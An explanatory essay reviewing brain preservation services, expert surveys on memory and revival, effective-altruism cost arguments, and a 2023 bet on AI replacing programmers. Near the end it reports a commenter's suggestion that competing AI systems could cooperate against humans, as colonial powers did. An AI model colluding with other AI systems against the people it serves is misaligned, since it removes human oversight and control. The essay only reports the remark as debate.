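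The price list has no cheaper rate for people who die near Salem, although the Cryonics Society says that the service considers hardship. Members pay $150 a year and get 20% off after two years, which lowers the price by $9,000 to $36,000. Their fees also count towards the bill. Even at the member price, Sparks is no longer the cheapest option. Harms puts the Cryonics Institute at $28,000, without emergency response, while Alcor charges about $80,000 for a head and Nectome $250,000 for a whole body.

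### Should anyone be selling this yet?

The Brain Preservation Foundation wants researchers to test preservation procedures before anyone offers them as a medical service. In a 2018 letter supporting aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, Hayworth wrote that researchers should first test the entire human procedure, including its quality checks, in animals or donated human bodies, and publish the results for doctors to review. He had already explained why in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, which was aimed at Alcor and similar companies. He argued that selling unproven methods makes it impossible for mainstream scientists to discuss the subject civilly. This objection applies even if every client understands the risk, because selling unproven methods harms the whole field.

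Harms, an AI alignment researcher at MIRI, raised a narrower problem in his 2026 LessWrong post about Nectome. Sparks had published images of well-preserved human tissue, but Harms argued that it is easy to find good patches in a generally damaged brain. He challenged Sparks to show, through a sceptical third party, that its preservation was as good as Nectome's.

A research scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation replied in the comments. McKenzie has that job, but it is unconfirmed that he wrote the reply. The scientist accepted that the organisation had not yet found the conditions for reliably preserving connections throughout a human brain, and added that no organisation had met the Foundation's standard. On the charge of cherry-picking, the scientist pointed out that an outside laboratory had prepared and imaged the tissue for the electron microscope study, that the team had released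 every image it received, and that the paper had been peer reviewed. The organisation concentrates on human brains because, in the scientist's view, other researchers have already shown that fixation at the moment of death can preserve a laboratory animal's whole connectome. Working on donated bodies also gives the staff practice.

This answers the worry about hidden images fairly well, and anyone who distrusts the team's grades can now grade the images themselves. It doesn't address the tissue that nobody imaged, and peer reviewers read the paper without resampling the brains. A stronger test would sample the brains of the next twenty clients or donors in order, with outsiders choosing the sampling sites at random and people who don't know each brain's history grading the results.

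The fact that nobody else has met the standard is a weak defence, because Hayworth argued that organisations should wait until they have. A better defence is that people who die this year cannot wait, and their brains will certainly decay without preservation. That seems a good enough reason to let informed adults choose preservation. But this defence was easier to accept when the service was free and every case was part of a study, because a $45,000 fee gives the organisation more reason to sound confident.

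Nectome hasn't met the standard either, but its evidence has a different gap. Song's team has preserved whole pig brains by starting within minutes of death, and the company plans to accept only people whose deaths can also be scheduled. When Harms visited in March 2026, it had not yet preserved a paying human client. Its pigs were young and healthy and had not died from the drugs that patients swallow in Oregon. Harms estimated a 45% chance that full perfusion would be impossible in at least a quarter of human cases. Sparks works with the bodies of people who died in ordinary ways, often many hours earlier, so its studies are better evidence of the preservation most clients would get, though they also show more damage.

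How much this matters depends partly on how quickly the brain's vessels close. Harms thinks that after fifteen minutes at normal temperature, most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off. In an earlier comment, McKenzie doubted that there was any firm limit. He noted that researchers have revived animals after up to thirty minutes without blood flow to the brain, and that results vary for reasons nobody understands. If he is right, prompt teams have a better chance with unplanned deaths than Harms allows. But flying a team across the country takes far longer than thirty minutes, so most of those clients will depend on soaking.

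The service employs several of the researchers, including McKenzie, so they have an interest in the results. Nonetheless, they have reported unfavorable findings in their papers, including blocked capillaries, swollen brains and damage in every human thalamus they examined. Crary and his colleagues at Mount Sinai provide some outside scrutiny, but they are not independent because they are co-authors.

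The interest could do more harm by biasing judgments about how good preservation needs to be. The service tells clients that its research suggests "potentially sufficient structural preservation up to 24-48 hours after legal death". Yet the damage to the thalamus appeared even in a brain preserved after two and a half hours. The claim therefore relies heavily on McKenzie's view that an untraceable brain may still be recoverable. The service does warn that the time limit is poorly understood, and that people who make confident claims about it usually don't know what they are talking about.

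It is less careful about its competitors, calling its method "superior in quality to traditional cryonics". Hayworth has some evidence for this, because standard cryonics methods failed the Foundation's test even under ideal laboratory conditions. But a fixed brain that perfused badly could be in worse shape than one a skilled cryonics team cooled promptly. Settling that would require independent graders to compare human brains preserved by each method after similar delays.

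## Surveys of experts, forum writing and a bet on AI

Independent graders could compare how well preserved two brains look, but nobody can yet test whether a preserved brain still holds a memory, so McKenzie has helped to survey neuroscientists and doctors about their views. He ran both surveys with Emil Kendziorra and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne who wrote *The Future Loves You*, a 2024 book in favour of abolishing death. Zeleznikow-Johnston was halfway through writing the book in 2022, when he and McKenzie discussed brain preservation under one of McKenzie's forum posts.

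### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed 273 specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 replied (12.1%). They also emailed 3,830 people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). The 230 people who finished the survey each got a gift card worth $75 or $20.

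With response rates that low, the respondents may not be typical. But the invitation described the survey only as about the neuroscience of memory, so brain preservation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. Yet only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static map of a whole brain, even one that showed individual molecules. Another 32.1% disagreed. A complete map would include all the connections, so many respondents apparently thought that interpreting it would require additional information. When asked what else might be required, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental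 states.

Some of the disagreement may be over the word "storage". According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, molecular neuroscientists use it to mean something concrete, such as a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of information as being in the computations that circuits perform. About nine in ten respondents came from COSYNE.

The paper also mentions that in mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, dendritic spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when rewarmed. Something other than the spines presumably determines where they regrow, which is a problem for the view that memories are just patterns of spines. If the same thing happens in a human brain that technicians cool before fixing it, some spines could be missing from the preserved tissue without the memory being lost.

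Respondents then estimated the chance that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have believed a figure near the median. Their own estimates correlated strongly (ρ = 0.76) with their guesses about what others would say, which suggests they tended to think their colleagues agreed with them. The median was 30% among the engram specialists and 50% among the COSYNE group. That difference could be due to chance, but the survey included so few specialists that it could easily have missed a real difference.

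The median estimate was a 40% chance of a whole brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories if researchers had only the preserved brain and general data about the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. A preservation service wouldn't normally have such recordings, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that someone would emulate a *C. elegans* worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, which would mean storing today's brains for about a century.

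The LessWrong post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* argues that these results should change a lot of minds. They should certainly change the mind of anyone who assumed neuroscientists consider the idea absurd. But the questions were about ideal preservation of a laboratory animal, and the damaged human brains in the Salem group's own studies were preserved far less well.

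### What doctors would allow

In October 2025 the same team surveyed 150 US primary care physicians and 184 other specialists for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They recruited the doctors through Sermo, an online community that verifies doctors' registration, and paid the primary care physicians $28 and the other specialists $43.

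This time the invitation named "preservation procedures" in its title, so doctors curious about the subject may have been more likely to accept. The team rejected 41 people who finished in under three minutes, a lenient cut-off for a survey that was supposed to take about fifteen.

| Question | Yes or probably | No or probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Is future revival plausible? | 27.9% | 47.0% |
| Should doctors be allowed to give a dying patient anticoagulants to improve preservation? | 70.7% | 11.7% |
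| Should preservation be legal after an assisted death? | 68.0% | 11.4% |
| Should it be legal to start once the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops? | 44.3% | 28.8% |
| Can helping a distressed patient get preservation be compassionate care? | 58.1% | 20.1% |
| Are you comfortable with a patient choosing it? | 49.1% | 30.0% |

The survey also described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to the synapses and the positions of key molecules. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future.

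A client of an existing service would have a lower chance of waking up than this, because they would also need preservation of that quality, storage that lasted, and a society able and willing to revive them. If each of those had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 3%. The paper compares 25.5% with the 22.0% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. It acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison is still misleading, because the 22.0% comes from real patients and the 25.5% is a guess about something nobody has ever seen.

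The answers about medical practice are more useful. Doctors have experience prescribing for dying patients, and their willingness to help will partly determine how well people are preserved. Anticoagulants could reduce the clots that block perfusion. Starting preservation before the heart stops would avoid the delay, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of nowhere that permits it.

The wording of the questions probably increased support, however. The question about anticoagulants included the statement that these drugs "have been found to substantially reduce this problem", and asked whether prescribing them should be allowable, not whether the respondent would do it. The question about compassionate care described a patient whose distress had already been relieved by the prospect of preservation. The paper also overstates one result when it says that "the vast majority" of doctors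 consider preservation ethically equivalent to existing schemes for experimental treatments. About two-thirds gave answers that fit this description: 39.2% called the two similarly problematic, which does not imply approval, and 28.4% saw no significant difference.

Doctors who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates (ρ = 0.26). The survey can't show whether learning about preservation makes people more confident or whether people who already like the idea read more about it.

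McKenzie himself made the best criticism of both surveys' headline figures, years before either came out. In 2022 he wrote that after studying the topic for years he had "no idea how people are making these probability estimates", and that combining them didn't seem very helpful. No neuroscientist or doctor has ever been able to check a prediction about revival against the outcome, as a weather forecaster can the next day. The surveys are good evidence that many experts don't dismiss the idea, but only weak evidence about whether it will work.

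### Brain preservation as a charitable cause

That remark comes from the proposal McKenzie made to effective altruists in March 2022. He argued that preserving people might be among the cheapest ways to buy quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year in full health. He assumed that preservation costs $10,000 and that a revived person could enjoy 10,000 more good years, since ageing would no longer be a problem. If revival were certain, each QALY would cost $1. If the chance of revival were 1%, each would cost $100, about the same as a 2016 estimate for malaria nets.

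The result depends mostly on the assumed lifespan. If revived people got 1,000 good years, preservation would need a 10% chance of success to match the nets, and if they got 100 years, it would need to be certain to work. Price also matters. At the $45,000 that Sparks Brain Preservation now charges, preservation would need a 4.5% chance even if revived people got 10,000 good years.

The most damaging objection in the comments was that reducing the risk of human extinction could save lives for less money. One reader supposed that spending between $100 million and $1 billion could reduce that risk by 0.01%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125–1,250 each. A $10,000 preservation would cost more per person even if it always worked. McKenzie basically agreed that such an opportunity, if anyone could find one, would be a better use of extra money than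 funding brain preservation for its direct effects.

McKenzie could have challenged the reader's calculation more strongly. By counting people rather than years of life, the reader assumed that those who escape extinction would live as long as those who are revived. The reader thought this was reasonable if the threat was AI, but less so if it was a pandemic. If the survivors lived only forty more years each, preventing extinction would cost about $3–31 per year of life, while preservation with a 25% chance of success would cost $4. The comparison depends on guesses about the far future that neither of them could check.

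Other readers asked why anyone should revive the dead when a future society could create new people. McKenzie conceded that nearly all of the QALYs in his argument depend on the assumption that extending an existing life is better than replacing it. Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out that this is an old dispute among utilitarians. On a "total" view, the amount of welfare matters, regardless of who has it, while "person-affecting" views give priority to particular people. McKenzie finds the idea that people are replaceable so counterintuitive that it is "difficult to think about".

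Many people share that intuition, but it doesn't answer one reader's question about how much better revival is than creation, and why. McKenzie's main reason was the psychological and social harm of involuntary death. As the reader noted, most of a preserved person's friends and relatives would be dead or preserved themselves by the time of revival. Preservation might still comfort people while they are alive, but that is a much smaller benefit than 10,000 years.

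Another objection was that a revived person would only be a copy. Zeleznikow-Johnston and McKenzie both replied that people whose brain activity stops during deep cooling for surgery are not usually thought to have died and been replaced. This is a good reply if future doctors repair the original brain. It is less convincing for emulation, because the original brain never starts working again, whereas a surgical patient's does. McKenzie doesn't regard copying as a real problem, but he linked to an essay on the subject instead of arguing the point in the thread.

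The practical objections may have mattered most. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that fixed costs make up most of the price of cryonics because it has so few customers, and that more customers could also improve the chance of success. Another reader saw no good way to donate and thought cryonics grew mainly through peer pressure. McKenzie agreed there were no obvious high-value places to give, although his post had ended by calling the field a great place for donors. He said he hoped to work more on the practical side, and within about two years he was working for the service in Salem.

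### Who wants to be preserved?

In *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics*, McKenzie used the 2023 survey of LessWrong readers to test whether people stay away from cryonics because they don't expect it to work, in which case better evidence should bring them in. Respondents estimated the chance of a successful revival, assuming that no catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. The median estimate was 5% among people with no interest in cryonics, 10% among those considering it and 17.5% among those who had signed up. It was highest, at 30%, among the "cryocrastinators", who wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it.

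McKenzie concluded that other factors must matter much more. The cryocrastinators show that optimism isn't enough, but the gap between 5% and 17.5% is not trivial, and the post doesn't give a correlation. One commenter suggested adjusting for age, since young people have less money, less reason to hurry, and can expect the technology to improve before they need it. Another thought that many people worry about waking up in a bad future, and McKenzie agreed.

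An earlier analysis, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, found more interest among effective altruists and people who described themselves as pro-choice. John Smart thanked "Andy" for the work in a comment, so McKenzie probably wrote this analysis too.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that each generation has accepted its own death and left the world to descendants it could not control, and that people who want to live forever are trying to freeze history in place. McKenzie (2024) replied in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* that many past societies believed in life after death, so it is wrong to say that everyone expected to die. He added that people from the past would probably adapt to the present given time, and that people change their minds while alive, as many did about gay marriage.

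The point about the afterlife is weak, because people who expected to go to heaven still expected to leave their farms to their children. The point about changing minds is better, but it shows only that progress can happen without death, not that it would happen as fast. Public opinion shifts partly because people are persuaded and partly because old opponents die, and McKenzie doesn't estimate how much each contributes. He also doesn't discuss power. A ruler or company founder who never died might block change even if everyone else welcomed it.

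Nostalgebraist had connected the fear of death with the fear of AI, treating AI as one more generation of descendants. McKenzie rejected this view, saying that "our children are not AIs". He argued that previous generations would have fought the replacement of all humans, including their own children.

### AI, emulation and the bet

McKenzie's main hope for AI is that it will help researchers infer missing structure in damaged brains, if humanity survives the arrival of very powerful systems. He doesn't think a record of a person's outputs, such as letters and recordings, could replace the preserved brain, because it contains only what the person chose to express. An AI trained on that record might sound just like the person but lack the memories the person never shared.

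McKenzie remarked on LessWrong (*All of Andy_McKenzie's Comments + Replies*) that many people, perhaps most, expect artificial general intelligence before whole brain emulation. If they are right, AI would probably do much of the work of building emulations, and the neuroscientists' date of 2125 could be far too late.

McKenzie also doubts that the first general AI will quickly far surpass humans, because constraints such as energy, money and regulation would limit its growth. He expects several competing AI systems, which might restrain one another, though he calls this highly uncertain. A user named Daniel Kokotajlo replied that rival AIs could still cooperate against humans, much as colonial powers fought each other while conquering other peoples. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* gives the same name for the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of superhuman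 AI.

In 2023 the two of them bet on whether companies would stop needing human programmers. McKenzie gave $50 to the Animal Welfare Fund, which Daniel had chosen. Daniel must give $100, adjusted for inflation since June 2023, to a charity of McKenzie's choice unless a reputable source reports by January 2027 that at least three companies are operating without needing human programmers. Each company must have annual revenue of at least $10 million and be of a type that would previously have relied on programmers. McKenzie paid first because Daniel expected that if he won, the world would be "well into the singularity" and money would be of little use.

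McKenzie spent $50 for a chance at $100 for his charity. Ignoring interest, the bet was worth making for him if his chance of winning was above 50%, and for Daniel if it was below. If the $50 could have earned 5% a year above inflation, it would have grown to about $59 by January 2027, and McKenzie would have needed a 59% chance to break even. Daniel put McKenzie's chance at about 40%, so his expected payout was about $40 in return for $50.

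The detailed terms favour McKenzie. Anyone who approves the AI's code or tells it what code to write counts as doing a programmer's job. Keeping programmers purely as a formality also counts in McKenzie's favour. If regulation stops companies from getting rid of their programmers, he decides whether they would otherwise have done so. A company could also get rid of all its programmers without any newspaper reporting it.

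By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people were still involved. These companies write unusually difficult software, so other companies are more likely to be the first to stop using programmers.

Three smaller businesses with simple products would be enough for Daniel to win, and it is unconfirmed whether any publication has already described three that qualify. With less than a month left, McKenzie is still more likely to win, mainly because the bet requires companies to need no programmers at all, and AI can do most of a programmer's work long before companies can do without programmers.
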